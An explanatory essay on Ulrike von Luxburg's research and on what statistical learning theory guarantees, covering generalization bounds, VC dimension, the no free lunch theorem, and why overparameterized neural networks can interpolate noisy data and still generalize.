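# Ulrike von Luxburg on what statistical learning theory can and cannot guarantee

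## Von Luxburg's work and the question learning theory asks

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when, and how well, rules inferred from a sample hold for new data. For example, developers train a spam filter on existing emails and then use it on new ones. The theory tries to state the conditions under which doing so is safe. Ulrike von Luxburg, professor of the theory of machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany, has worked on such conditions since the early 2000s. In 2008 she and Bernhard Schölkopf, then her colleague at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, wrote an introduction to the theory for people outside the field.

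Von Luxburg trained as a mathematician and received her diploma in 2001, according to the University of Tübingen's *CV and awards* page. She did her doctoral research at the Max Planck Institute, then led a research group on learning theory before taking a chair in Hamburg in 2012 and one in Tübingen in 2015. Much of her work concerns clustering, or sorting data into groups without being given the correct groups in advance. Her 2007 tutorial covered spectral clustering, a method that finds groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix built on the similarities between data points. In 2022 it won the Bernoulli Society's prize for an outstanding survey article in statistics.

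She has also held leadership roles in the field. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), the large annual machine learning conference, lists her and Isabelle Guyon as general chairs for 2017. She and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens are the spokespeople for Tübingen's research cluster on machine learning in science. The cluster has funding for seven more years from 2026, according to the University of Tübingen's *We Made It* (2025). With Michele Finck and Stefan Thomas, she also coordinates the CZS Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law, where computer scientists and lawyers study how AI and law affect each other.

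On her web page, von Luxburg describes her research as "giving formal guarantees to some algorithms, and proving how other algorithms systematically fail". According to the University of Tübingen's *Our research* page, most researchers try to show that their algorithms work well in many cases, while her group likes to find the circumstances in which popular algorithms provably do not. Its list of such papers includes *Limits of spectral clustering* (2004), *When do random forests fail?* (2018) and *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020). Spectral clustering also appears on a separate list of formal guarantees, in *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008). The two kinds of result are compatible because a guarantee holds under stated conditions, and a proof of failure identifies conditions under which the guarantee is impossible. A bad benchmark score is much less informative, because the fault could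 lie with the method, the tuning or the data.

### A spam filter in the theory's terms

In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) build their account on the simplest task, sorting objects into two classes, as a spam filter does. They chose it because the theory of learning from labeled examples was mature, while much of the theory of learning without labels was "still in its infancy". Clustering, the subject of much of von Luxburg's own work, belongs to the immature part.

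An *example* is an object paired with its *label*. Here the object is an email, and the label is "spam" or "not spam". A *classifier* is a rule that assigns one of the two labels to every possible email. A learning algorithm takes in a batch of examples, the training data, and picks one classifier from a *function class*, the set of rules available to it. A very small function class might contain only rules of the form "spam if the email contains this word", one for each word in a dictionary. A larger one might contain rules that weigh thousands of words against one another.

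Learning theory needs an assumption that connects the training emails with future ones. The standard one is the *i.i.d. assumption*, which says that all examples, old and new, come independently from one fixed probability distribution over emails and their labels. This distribution can have any shape, whereas classical statistics usually starts from a particular family of distributions and estimates its parameters. The labels may also be partly random, which is realistic because people who sort emails by hand make mistakes. The learner does not know the distribution and sees only the training sample.

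In other respects the theory assumes a lot. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call independence "a rather strong assumption" and give drug discovery as a case that violates it heavily. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists have labels for only a few carefully selected compounds, which do not represent the untested ones. Spam filtering is more likely to violate the assumption that the distribution is fixed. Spammers reword their messages once filters start to catch them, so next year's emails come from a different distribution.

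Given the assumption, it becomes possible to define what a good filter is. A *loss* function puts a cost on each single decision. The plainest choice is a loss of 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The *training error* is the average loss on the training data: if the filter mislabels 300 of the 10,000 emails it learned from, its training error is 3%. The *risk*, or true error, is the average loss over the whole distribution, which with this loss is simply the probability that the filter gets a new email wrong. In symbols, for a classifier f, an email X and its label Y,

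training error(f) = (1/n) · [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

R(f) = expected value of loss(X, Y, f(X)).

The user of the filter cares about R(f), which nobody can calculate because the distribution is unknown. We can calculate the training error, and a good part of the theory is about when it can substitute for R(f).

A classifier *generalizes* well if its training error is close to its risk, the error rate expected on new data. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. A filter that mislabels 40% of the training emails and 40% of new ones generalizes perfectly, but it is too inaccurate to use. Tossing a coin for each email also generalizes well. When a classifier generalizes well, its training error is a fair estimate of its error rate in use, so a useful filter must also have a low training error. The damaging case in practice is a low training error with a much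 higher risk, because the developers then wrongly believe they have a good filter.

### The best possible filter

Even the best possible rule usually has a risk above zero. Two people may receive the same newsletter when only one of them signed up for it. If the computer's description of the email leaves out who signed up, the same input has two correct labels, and any rule will sometimes be wrong. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 meters tall were men, the best guess at that height would still be wrong 40% of the time.

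For each email x, let η(x) be the probability that its label is "spam". The *Bayes classifier* labels x "spam" if η(x) is at least one half and "not spam" otherwise. It has the lowest possible risk under the 0-or-1 loss, called the Bayes risk. The rule is easy to state, but it can't be used directly because η depends on the unknown distribution. The practical aim is to use a sample to find a classifier whose risk is close to the Bayes risk.

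A learning algorithm is *consistent* if the risk of the classifier it outputs converges to the best achievable risk as the number of training examples grows without limit. More exactly, for any ε > 0, the probability that the risk exceeds the best achievable risk by more than ε must go to zero. "Best achievable" can mean either the lowest risk within the algorithm's own function class or the Bayes risk, and authors do not always say which they mean. An algorithm is *universally* consistent if this convergence happens for every distribution, which is the version that matters when the true distribution is unknown.

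Some sensible methods fail this test, including the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives a new email the label of the most similar email in the training data. An example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf can be adapted to spam. If nine in ten messages to an address are spam and nothing in a message indicates which, the Bayes classifier always answers "spam" and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbor rule errs when the training email is spam and the new one is not, with probability 0.9 × 0.1, and when the reverse is true, with probability 0.1 × 0.9, so it is wrong 18% of the time.

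More data does not help, because even with a million stored emails the rule still copies one label, and its risk is still about 18%. Its training error is zero, because each stored email is its own nearest neighbor (as long as no two are identical). This is the damaging case described earlier, in a method simple enough to analyze by hand. A majority vote among a hundred neighbors does much better, since "not spam" will hardly ever be the most common label among them. If the number of neighbors grows with the sample size, but more slowly, the method becomes consistent.

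Consistency is still a modest demand. On its research page, the group gives it as an example of the "basic suitability tests" that some algorithms pass and others fail, which seems the right weight to give it. An algorithm that fails will stay short of the best result on some problems, no matter how much data its users collect. Even an algorithm that passes may need more emails than anyone will ever have, because consistency describes the risk only in the limit, not how fast it falls. A guarantee for a sample of a given size requires a generalization bound, a ceiling on the risk that holds with high probability.

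### Two sources of excess error

A filter can fall short of the Bayes classifier for two quite different reasons. Let g be the filter that the algorithm learned, h the best filter in its function class, and b the Bayes classifier. Then

R(g) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(h)] + [R(h) − R(b)].

The first bracket is the *estimation error*, which arises because the sample is finite. The class contained a better filter, but the learner did not identify it from the training data. The second is the *approximation error*, which comes from the limits of the class and does not involve chance. Even a learner who knew the whole distribution could do no better than h using that class. Statisticians call these variance and bias, terms they first used for regression with squared error.

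Suppose the Bayes risk is 2%, the best one-word rule has a risk of 5%, and the one-word rule the algorithm picked has a risk of 9%. Of the seven percentage points above the Bayes risk, four are estimation error and three are approximation error. Collecting more emails will reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error. Allowing rules that combine many words will reduce the approximation error, but it may increase the estimation error, because with so many more rules to choose from, a bad one is more likely to fit the training emails by luck. The developers see only the training error, so they can't observe either of these errors directly.

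If the algorithm could choose among all conceivable rules, the approximation error would vanish, but picking the rule with the lowest training error would be inconsistent. A small regression example in the 2008 text shows why. A handful of points, plotting the force needed to drag an object over a rough surface against the object's weight, lie almost on a straight line. A wiggly curve passes through every point exactly, while a straight line misses most of them slightly. Whichever of the two is the truth, the other has a high risk. A physicist would choose the line without hesitating and attribute the misses to measurement error, but that preference does not come from the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf ask what exactly makes the line simpler, why simplicity should bring it nearer the truth, and how much extra training error is acceptable in exchange for simplicity.

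At this stage, they answer with a picture in which the approximation error falls and the estimation error rises as the function class grows more complex, and the total risk is lowest at some "moderate" complexity. Deep learning later cast doubt on this picture.

### Four questions, and a handbook of logic

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf assign the theory four questions:

- Which tasks can computers learn at all, and which can they not?
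- What must one assume for learning to succeed?
- What properties does a learning algorithm need?
- What guarantees can one give on its results?

The first question asks for negative results as well as positive ones, which fits von Luxburg's later habit of proving failures. The answer to the second cannot be "none". No algorithm can always predict correctly, as her group's page says, and the no free lunch theorem makes precise the related point that a guarantee of successful learning needs some assumption about the distribution. A guarantee for the spam filter answers the fourth question, but it depends on the answers to the second and third and is only as good as they are. In the *Research Overview* of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the institute's learning theory group describes the goal as assessing whether the results of learning algorithms are trustworthy, given that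 the data are a sample from some unknown truth. The group also describes some branches of the theory as "more or less solved", a claim that concerns theorems within the framework and leaves open how well the framework fits a given application.

According to the 2008 text, the theory's founders also had a philosophical motive. They wanted to know "what it is that allows us to draw valid conclusions from empirical data", which is the old problem of induction. The published version, von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2011), is accordingly a chapter in the inductive logic volume of the *Handbook of the History of Logic*. The computer science bibliography dblp lists other chapters in the volume on Karl Popper, Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach, and two on Bayesianism. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf promise a "gentle, non-technical overview" for readers without a deep background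 in mathematics, statistics or computer science, though they expect some comfort with notation and basic probability.

Many philosophical treatments of induction begin with a person's known degrees of belief and ask how evidence should change them, whereas learning theory begins with an objective probability that nobody knows. *Statistical Learning Theory as a Framework for the Philosophy of Induction*, a separate chapter listed in Princeton's research catalogue, draws this contrast and recommends learning theory as an excellent framework for the philosophy of induction.

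Teachers of machine learning also used the overview. It was the only recommended reading for a lecture in ETH Zurich's *Beyond i.i.d. learning* (2021), a seminar on what happens when algorithms interact with a changing environment. In the lecture, *A brief overview of statistical learning theory*, Michael Muehlebach planned to go through the standard bounds and then show cases in which their assumptions fail. The same ideas still appear in current courses. Kasy (2026), in *Foundations of machine learning*, lecture slides for economists at Oxford, presents the trade-off between approximation and estimation error as a main takeaway.

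Von Luxburg's teaching has changed since the overview but still covers its subject. The University of Tübingen's *Statistical Machine Learning (Summer term 2020)* (2020) described a course covering many of the standard algorithms, along with consistency and generalization bounds. Its reading list opens with her remark that no textbook covers machine learning the way she wants, and does not include the overview. In the 2026 information sheet for the same course, *Statistical Machine Learning*, von Luxburg (2026) tells students that the class will not explain many algorithms and will concentrate on the statistical principles that make learning possible. The slides for the University of Tübingen's *Statistical Machine Learning (Summer term 2026)* (2026) keep a unit on bounding the function class, and later units cover the validity of data and measurements, models with so many parameters that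 they can fit their training data exactly, and machine learning in society.

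## The 2008 overview: guarantees and the assumptions they need

Developers can compute a spam filter's training error but not its risk, so a guarantee has to limit the gap between the two. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf develop such a guarantee in stages, starting with a single rule chosen before seeing any data.

### One rule, fixed in advance

Take the rule "spam if the email contains the word *prize*". Its loss on each email is 0 or 1. Under the i.i.d. assumption, its training error is therefore an average of n independent draws of a quantity whose mean is the risk. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the risk as n grows. An inequality due to Chernoff, which Hoeffding generalized in 1963, limits how far apart they are likely to be:

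P(|training error − risk| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of error of √(log(2/0.05)/(2n)), with natural logarithms here and below. For 10,000 emails this is about 1.4 percentage points. If the rule mislabels 30% of the sample, we can be 95% confident that its risk is between 28.6% and 31.4%. The 95% refers to the draw of the emails. Up to one sample in twenty may be so unrepresentative that the risk lies outside the margin, and the developers can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

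The formula doesn't depend on the distribution or on how complicated the rule is, but it applies only if the rule doesn't depend on the data. In learning, the rule always depends on the data. The basic method, *empirical risk minimization*, picks the rule in the function class with the lowest training error.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use a classifier that memorizes to show how far training error can be from risk. The objects are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 otherwise. The classifier stores the training examples. It returns the stored label for a stored number and +1 for any other number, so its training error is 0. A new number almost never matches a stored one, so the classifier almost always answers +1 and is wrong half the time. Its risk of 1/2 is no better than tossing a coin, even though a perfect rule exists.

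Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each rule taken separately. In *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, a tutorial that the overview cites, Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain that each rule has a different small set of misleading samples. A learner that searches for a low training error is likely to pick a rule for which its sample is misleading. If a thousand rules each guess the labels of ten emails at random, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%.

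Developers can get around this by testing the filter on 10,000 emails kept out of training. The filter is a fixed rule for those emails, so the margin of 1.4 points applies again. This gives them a sound estimate after training, but it doesn't explain why training should produce a good filter.

### All the rules at once

The theory requires training error and risk to be close for every rule in the class simultaneously, a property called *uniform convergence*. The two are then close for whichever rule the learner chooses, regardless of how it chooses.

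The *union bound* extends this to a finite class. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so with m rules, the chance that any of them is off by ε or more is at most 2m exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 one-word rules and 10,000 emails, the 95% margin is about 2.3 points. With a million rules it is only 3.0, because the margin depends on m only through its logarithm.

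Uniform convergence also limits the estimation error. The chosen rule's risk is at most ε above its training error. That training error is no higher than the training error of the best rule in the class, which is at most ε above the best rule's risk. So choosing a rule from a sample adds at most 2ε to the risk, or 4.6 percentage points with 1,000 rules.

Most useful classes are infinite, since the weight a filter puts on a word can be any real number, and then the union bound gives nothing. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem with a *ghost sample*, an imaginary second batch of n examples from the same distribution. Suppose some rule's training error is more than ε away from its risk. On the ghost sample, that rule's error rate will be within ε/2 of its risk with probability at least one half, provided nε² is at least 2. In that case its error rates on the two samples differ by more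 than ε/2. Hence

P(some rule's training error is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 · P(some rule's two error rates differ by more than ε/2).

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown risk. It involves only 2n emails, and two rules that agree on all of these emails count as one, so even an infinite class can label them in at most 2²ⁿ ways. The *shattering coefficient* N(F, n) is the largest number of different labelings that the class F can produce on any n points.

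The union bound now works with labelings in place of rules. In their proof, Bousquet and colleagues hold the 2n points fixed and toss a coin for each training example to decide whether it changes places with its ghost partner. For any single labeling, a large difference between the two halves is then as unlikely as a very lopsided run of coin tosses. In the overview's version the result is

P(some rule is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 N(F, 2n) exp(−nε²/4).

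Solving for ε as before gives the central guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √((4/n) · (log(2N(F, 2n)) + log(1/δ))).

(The overview has N(F, n) in this last formula, apparently a slip, since the line it comes from has N(F, 2n).)

### When the margin means something

Whether the bound is useful depends on how fast the shattering coefficient grows. If the class can label all 2n points in every way, as a class of memorizers can, then N(F, 2n) is 2²ⁿ. For 10,000 emails and 95% confidence, the margin is then about 235 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%. Collecting more emails doesn't help, because the logarithm of 2²ⁿ grows in proportion to n and cancels the division by n.

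The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Several mathematicians proved independently that if the VC dimension is a finite number d, the shattering coefficient is at most (en/d)ᵈ once n reaches d. The coefficient therefore doubles with each added point up to d points, then grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

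On 20,000 points, a class of VC dimension 10 can produce at most about 10³⁷ of the roughly 10⁶⁰²⁰ conceivable labelings. With 10,000 emails, the margin added to the training error is about 19 percentage points, so a filter from this class with a training error of 3% has a risk of at most 22%, with 95% confidence. This guarantee is valid but too weak to justify buying the filter. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 190,000 emails. The constants also vary between presentations, and those derived by Bousquet and colleagues give a margin of 27 points instead of the overview's 19.

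The bound is weaker for realistic filters. A filter that adds up weights for 5,000 words and compares the total with a threshold belongs to a class of VC dimension 5,001, which gives a margin of about 219 percentage points with 10,000 emails. By the same formula, the margin reaches 100 points at a VC dimension of about 540, and from there the bound is vacuous. The same problem later arose on a far larger scale with neural networks.

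In this example the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but in general the two can differ greatly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention rules that label a number by whether a sine wave is positive there. This class has one parameter, the wave's frequency, but its VC dimension is infinite. They criticize Karl Popper, and sometimes classical statistics, for treating the number of parameters as the measure of complexity.

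The VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable in principle, since empirical risk minimization is consistent within a class for every distribution if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. But the numerical guarantees it provides are crude, because it ignores what the data at hand, such as a particular set of emails, look like.

*Rademacher complexity* takes the data into account. Replace the true labels of the training emails with coin tosses σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and look for the rule that matches them best. Averaged over emails and coin tosses, the quality of the match is

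Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · (σ₁f(X₁) + … + σₙf(Xₙ)) ].

This is 1 if the class can fit any labels at all, and near 0 if even its best rule hardly beats chance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class then satisfies

risk ≤ training error + 2 Rad(F) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bousquet and colleagues also prove a version that developers can compute from the training sample alone. If the best rule in the class still gets 49% of the coin-toss labels wrong on average, then for 10,000 emails the capacity term is 2 points and the confidence term is 2.7, so the margin is under 5 points. This calculation takes extra computing time, since finding the best rule for random labels is about as hard as training the filter.

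### No free lunch

All of these bounds limit the gap between training error and risk, but none ensures that the training error is low. The *no free lunch theorem* shows that no algorithm is guaranteed a low risk on every distribution. For any learning algorithm, any sample size n and any ε > 0, there is a distribution on which the algorithm's expected risk is above 1/2 − ε, even though the Bayes risk is 0, meaning that some rule makes no mistakes.

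To see why, suppose there are a million equally likely emails, each labeled in advance by a coin toss. A sample of 10,000 reveals at most 1% of the labels. On the rest, the algorithm is wrong half the time, on average over all possible labelings. Its average risk is therefore at least 49.5%, and its risk on at least one labeling must be at least as high as that average. The VC bound still holds, so on such a labeling a filter from a low-capacity class would have a high training error as well as a high risk.

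Von Luxburg and Schölkopf also present a more sweeping version, in which all classifiers perform equally well on unseen objects when averaged over all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features, which gives eight kinds of bowl. After someone has tasted six kinds, the other two could turn out in four ways. Any prediction about those two is entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in one.

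They dispute the conclusion that all algorithms are therefore equivalent. The equivalence comes from giving every labeling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones, and so that learning is impossible. They see no justification for that assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf partly concede this when they remark that the average includes labelings made by coin tosses. The objection does not apply to the theorem about a single bad distribution, which involves no average.

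That theorem seems to contradict one that Stone proved in 1977. Until then, nobody knew whether any classifier reached the Bayes risk in the limit for every distribution. Stone showed that a majority vote among the k nearest neighbors does, provided k grows to infinity while k/n shrinks to zero (for example, k ≈ log n).

In Stone's theorem the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows, while in the no free lunch theorem the sample size is fixed first and the bad distribution may depend on it. With the million coin-toss emails, even a memorizer stops making mistakes once it has seen every email. But the developers don't know that there are a million, so they can't say when that will happen.

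There is also no universal rate of convergence. Bousquet and colleagues report that for any given algorithm and any sequence of numbers that falls to zero, however slowly, there is a noise-free distribution on which the algorithm's risk falls no faster than the sequence. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf attribute this to the approximation error. The estimation error shrinks at a rate that holds for all distributions. But to eliminate the approximation error as well, the learner has to use larger and larger classes as data comes in, and how fast these approach the Bayes classifier depends on the unknown distribution.

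Later work allows the rate to differ from one distribution to another. Bousquet (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, points out that the classical theory bounds only the upper envelope of the learning curves over all distributions, so a learning curve in practice can be far better than the worst-case bound. For problems that some rule in the class solves perfectly, the error on each distribution can fall in only three ways: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) adds a fourth rate, log(n)/n, for learners that only minimize the training error.

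Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the overview's reconciliation of no free lunch with learning theory "partial at best". The contrast between finite samples and the limit does reconcile no free lunch with Stone's theorem, but VC bounds hold for finite samples, so they need a different explanation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that empirical risk minimization takes two inputs, the data and a function class, and that its guarantee is relative to the class. This seems right, and it agrees with the overview's closing section, which describes the theory's statements as conditional on the class.

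### What the guarantees assume

The bounds require nothing of the distribution's shape. They do depend on how the data came about and on what the developers did with them:

- The examples are independent draws. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this safe for images of digits handwritten by many different people. It fails in their drug discovery example, so a margin computed from the hand-picked compounds need not hold for the untested ones.
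- The distribution stays the same between training and use. The overview mentions research on training and test data that differ, under the name "covariate shift", but leaves it outside the standard setting.
- The function class was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Developers who try several classes and keep the one that fits best have in effect searched all of them, and the capacity term has to cover the whole search.

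Some of these conditions can be loosened. In *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds* (2004), Catoni proves bounds for examples that are independent but come from different distributions. Similar results can also hold when the examples depend only weakly on one another. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf warn that stronger dependence can make universal consistency impossible. The formulas still produce a number when a condition fails, so the chemists could enter their sample size and training error and get a margin that looks as trustworthy as the one for the digits.

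### Sharper bounds and their price

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe two common complaints about the classical bounds. A bound covers every rule in the class, so the worst rule determines its size, even though sensible algorithms don't tend to pick that rule. It also covers every distribution, so its size may reflect "completely unnatural distributions which would never occur in practice". They discuss several remedies, each of which uses more knowledge about the problem.

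*PAC-Bayesian* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") drop the equal treatment of rules. Before seeing the data, the developers give each rule f a weight π(f), with the weights summing to 1, according to how promising it looks. For a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √((log(1/π(f)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. With 10,000 emails, the margin is 1.4 points for a rule of weight one half, about the same as for a rule fixed in advance, and 2.9 points for a rule of weight one in a million. The developers have to choose the weights before seeing the emails, so they can't put all the weight on whichever rule does best. If their hunches were poor, the bound for the rule they end up with will be loose but still valid.

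Assumptions about the distribution can help more. If the labels are not too noisy, the error terms can shrink almost like 1/n, where the general bounds shrink like 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is roughly 0.0001 instead of 0.01. But this gives up the theory's main attraction, which was to assume nothing about the distribution. If the assumption is false, the guarantee may be false too, and the developers are unlikely to notice because, according to Bousquet and colleagues, it is not possible in general to estimate the parameters in these noise conditions. This makes it riskier than the PAC-Bayesian approach, where a bad guess only loosens the bound.

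Another approach relies on properties of the data that show up only during training. A linear classifier's *margin* (unlike the margins of error above) is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. If all the data lie in a ball of radius 1, linear classifiers with a margin of at least 0.5 have a VC dimension of at most 17, even if they assign weights to 5,000 different words. Strictly, this bound applies only if the developers knew beforehand that they would get such a margin. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that many people in machine learning are unaware of this problem. The "luckiness" framework solves it by letting the capacity term depend on how favorable the sample turned out to be, but the mathematics is much more complicated.

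Prior knowledge also enters in less mathematical ways. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider the choice of which inputs count as similar to be one of the most important, especially in practice. The choice of function class matters less in practice than in theory, because practitioners mostly use one of a few standard classes. The loss function also encodes prior knowledge. A spam filter that deletes an important message does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through, but both mistakes count equally under the 0-or-1 loss. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf also survey Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution over hypotheses, and methods that prefer the rule with the shortest description. They conclude that all of these approaches need assumptions and that learning never starts from a "tabula rasa".

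## Deep learning and the limits of the classical bounds

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before it and puts them through a simple nonlinear function, the *activation function*. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss on the training data, a procedure called gradient descent. Many networks have more weights than training examples, and developers often train them until the training error is almost zero. Such networks often do very well on new data, although they should do badly according to the 2008 picture, in which risk is lowest at moderate complexity.

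### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how badly the classical bounds fit this case. They used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. After training on the correct labels, a network with about 1.6 million weights classified 86% to 89% of the test images correctly, depending on which precautions against overfitting the researchers used. They then replaced every label with a random class and trained the network again with the same settings.

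The network fitted the random labels perfectly. Its error rate on the test images was 90%, no better than guessing, because the training labels were now unrelated to the images. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the training error stayed at zero, while the test error rose toward 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the fit to random labels was not quite perfect, but the researchers had not adjusted any settings for the new task.

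A bound that depends only on the function class, the sample size and the training error must have the same value for correct and random labels, because all three are the same in both cases. The risk with random labels is 90%, so a valid bound must be at least 90% in both cases, even though the actual error rate with correct labels is 11% to 14%.

Rademacher complexity leads to the same conclusion. A network that can fit labels chosen at random from ten classes can also fit random binary labels, so its Rademacher complexity on these images is close to the maximum of 1. The capacity term alone is about 100 percentage points or more, so the bound is vacuous.

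*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the experiment to rule out the possibility that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. If it did, training error and risk would be close, so the high risk on random labels would have come with a high training error. Explicit precautions against overfitting don't explain the difference either. With all of them off, the network still got about 86% of the test images right, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that such regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

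The experiment also separates two easily confused questions, why training succeeds and why the trained network generalizes. Minimizing a network's training error is hard in theory, because the loss can have many local minima in which gradient descent might get stuck. Yet training succeeded even on random labels. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, conclude that a proof that training converges may do nothing to explain why networks generalize.

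### What the experiment leaves standing

The theorems in the 2008 overview still hold, but von Luxburg says in her 2022 lecture slides that classical theory "can NOT explain why deep networks work". She adds that this does not make its bounds incorrect.

The overview's theorem that empirical risk minimization needs a class of finite VC dimension seems harder to reconcile with deep learning, but it concerns a learner that may return any rule with the lowest training error and must work on every distribution. A particular algorithm can succeed with a very rich class, as Stone's theorem shows for nearest neighbors. An algorithm can also do well on the distributions that occur in practice and fail on others. For a given sample size, the no free lunch theorem guarantees that deep networks do badly on some distributions, so part of the explanation for their success must lie in the distributions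 of real images and texts.

In *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, Mücke and Steinwart give an example in which performance on new data depends on which of many equally good fits is chosen. They study "inflated histograms", which divide the inputs into cells, predict one value per cell, and then correct the prediction in tiny regions around the training points. The corrections make the training error zero whatever the cell values are. Some of these rules have very good guarantees and others fail as badly as possible, although they come from the same class and fit the same data. They prove the same for sufficiently large neural networks.

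The sine-wave rules in the overview show that the number of parameters alone does not determine what a set of rules can fit. Zhang and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a count of the networks' weights because they tested directly what the networks could fit.

### Why a perfect fit need not be harmful

Fitting the training data exactly, including any wrong labels, is called *interpolation*. The nearest-neighbor rule does this. In the spam example with 10% label noise, its risk was 18%, while the best possible risk was 10%. Its risk was higher because it gives each new email the label of the nearest stored email, even when that label is wrong.

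Now suppose the filter copies a stored label only within a tiny patch around each training email, and takes a majority vote among many neighbors everywhere else. Its training error is still zero. If the patches contain a share s of new emails, its risk is about

0.18 · s + 0.10 · (1 − s).

For s = 1%, that is 10.08%. If s shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the filter interpolates the noise and still reaches the Bayes risk. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. Von Luxburg's slides show a smoother version, a weighted average of nearby labels in which a training point's weight becomes infinite as the new input approaches it. Mikhail Belkin and others studied this version and proved that it is consistent.

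Neural networks have no such device, so something else must lead them to a harmless interpolating function. The slides address this with *double descent*, which Belkin and colleagues described in 2019. As a model gains parameters, its risk first falls and then rises, as in the 2008 picture. The risk peaks around the point where the model can just fit all the training data, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. The risk peaked at about 40,000 weights, or some 50 hidden units.

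Von Luxburg offers an intuition for this. When a model is just large enough to fit the data, there may be only one function it can fit, and that function is unlikely to be a good one. A larger model can fit the data with many functions, some of which generalize. But they all fit the training data equally well, so that data can't be used to choose among them.

The training procedure can determine which of the solutions that fit the data is chosen, an effect called *implicit regularization*. This happens in linear regression with more weights than examples. If the only example has input (1, 2) and label 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent that starts from zero can only move along the direction of the input, so it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm, or length. With more examples, each step is a combination of the training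 inputs, and the result is again the minimum-norm solution, even though the training objective doesn't penalize large weights. Under certain conditions such solutions are consistent. A common proof splits the learned function into a smooth part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which fits the noise but hardly affects new predictions.

Von Luxburg writes in her slides that many of these results hold only in special cases, such as linear or very simple networks, and that they "start painting a picture". She also separates the question of why large networks work from the question of whether anyone needs them.

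### When interpolation needs spikes

Spikes are especially harmless in high dimensions because they take up so little volume. In 100 dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves less than 10⁻³⁰ of its volume. For common kernel methods and wide networks, earlier results on regression suggested that benign overfitting needs a dimension that grows with the sample size. That would be a serious restriction, because the number of measurements per example usually stays fixed as examples are added.

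*Mind the spikes* (2023), which von Luxburg wrote with Moritz Haas, David Holzmüller and Ingo Steinwart, shows that in fixed dimension, benign overfitting is possible if and only if the learned function's derivatives are large enough. A rough calculation in one dimension shows why. In this example, 10,000 inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the function leaves its smooth course at each of them to reach a noisy label. For these detours to cover only 1% of the line, each can be at most a millionth wide. To rise by 1 and come back within that width, the function needs a slope of at least 2 million. A function with moderate slopes can also fit the noisy labels, but it stays wrong over a large part of the line, and more data doesn't help.

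Haas and colleagues also construct a method that succeeds. It starts from a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Let K be the matrix of similarities among the training inputs, k(x) the list of similarities between a new input x and each of them, and y the list of training labels. Kernel ridge regression predicts

k(x)ᵀ (K + ρI)⁻¹ y,

where I is the identity matrix and the positive number ρ keeps the function from chasing noise. This method does not interpolate. Now add to the kernel ρ times a very narrow bump, which equals 1 when two inputs coincide and drops to almost 0 a tiny distance away. Write b(x) for the list of bump values at x. The similarity matrix becomes K + ρI, apart from negligible terms, and the function that interpolates with the new kernel is

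(k(x) + ρ b(x))ᵀ (K + ρI)⁻¹ y.

Away from the training inputs, b(x) is practically zero, so the prediction is the same as in ridge regression. At a training input, k(x) + ρb(x) is a row of K + ρI, and the formula returns exactly that input's training label. Haas and colleagues prove that, with suitable choices of ρ and the width of the bump, the error shrinks at the best possible rate as the sample grows.

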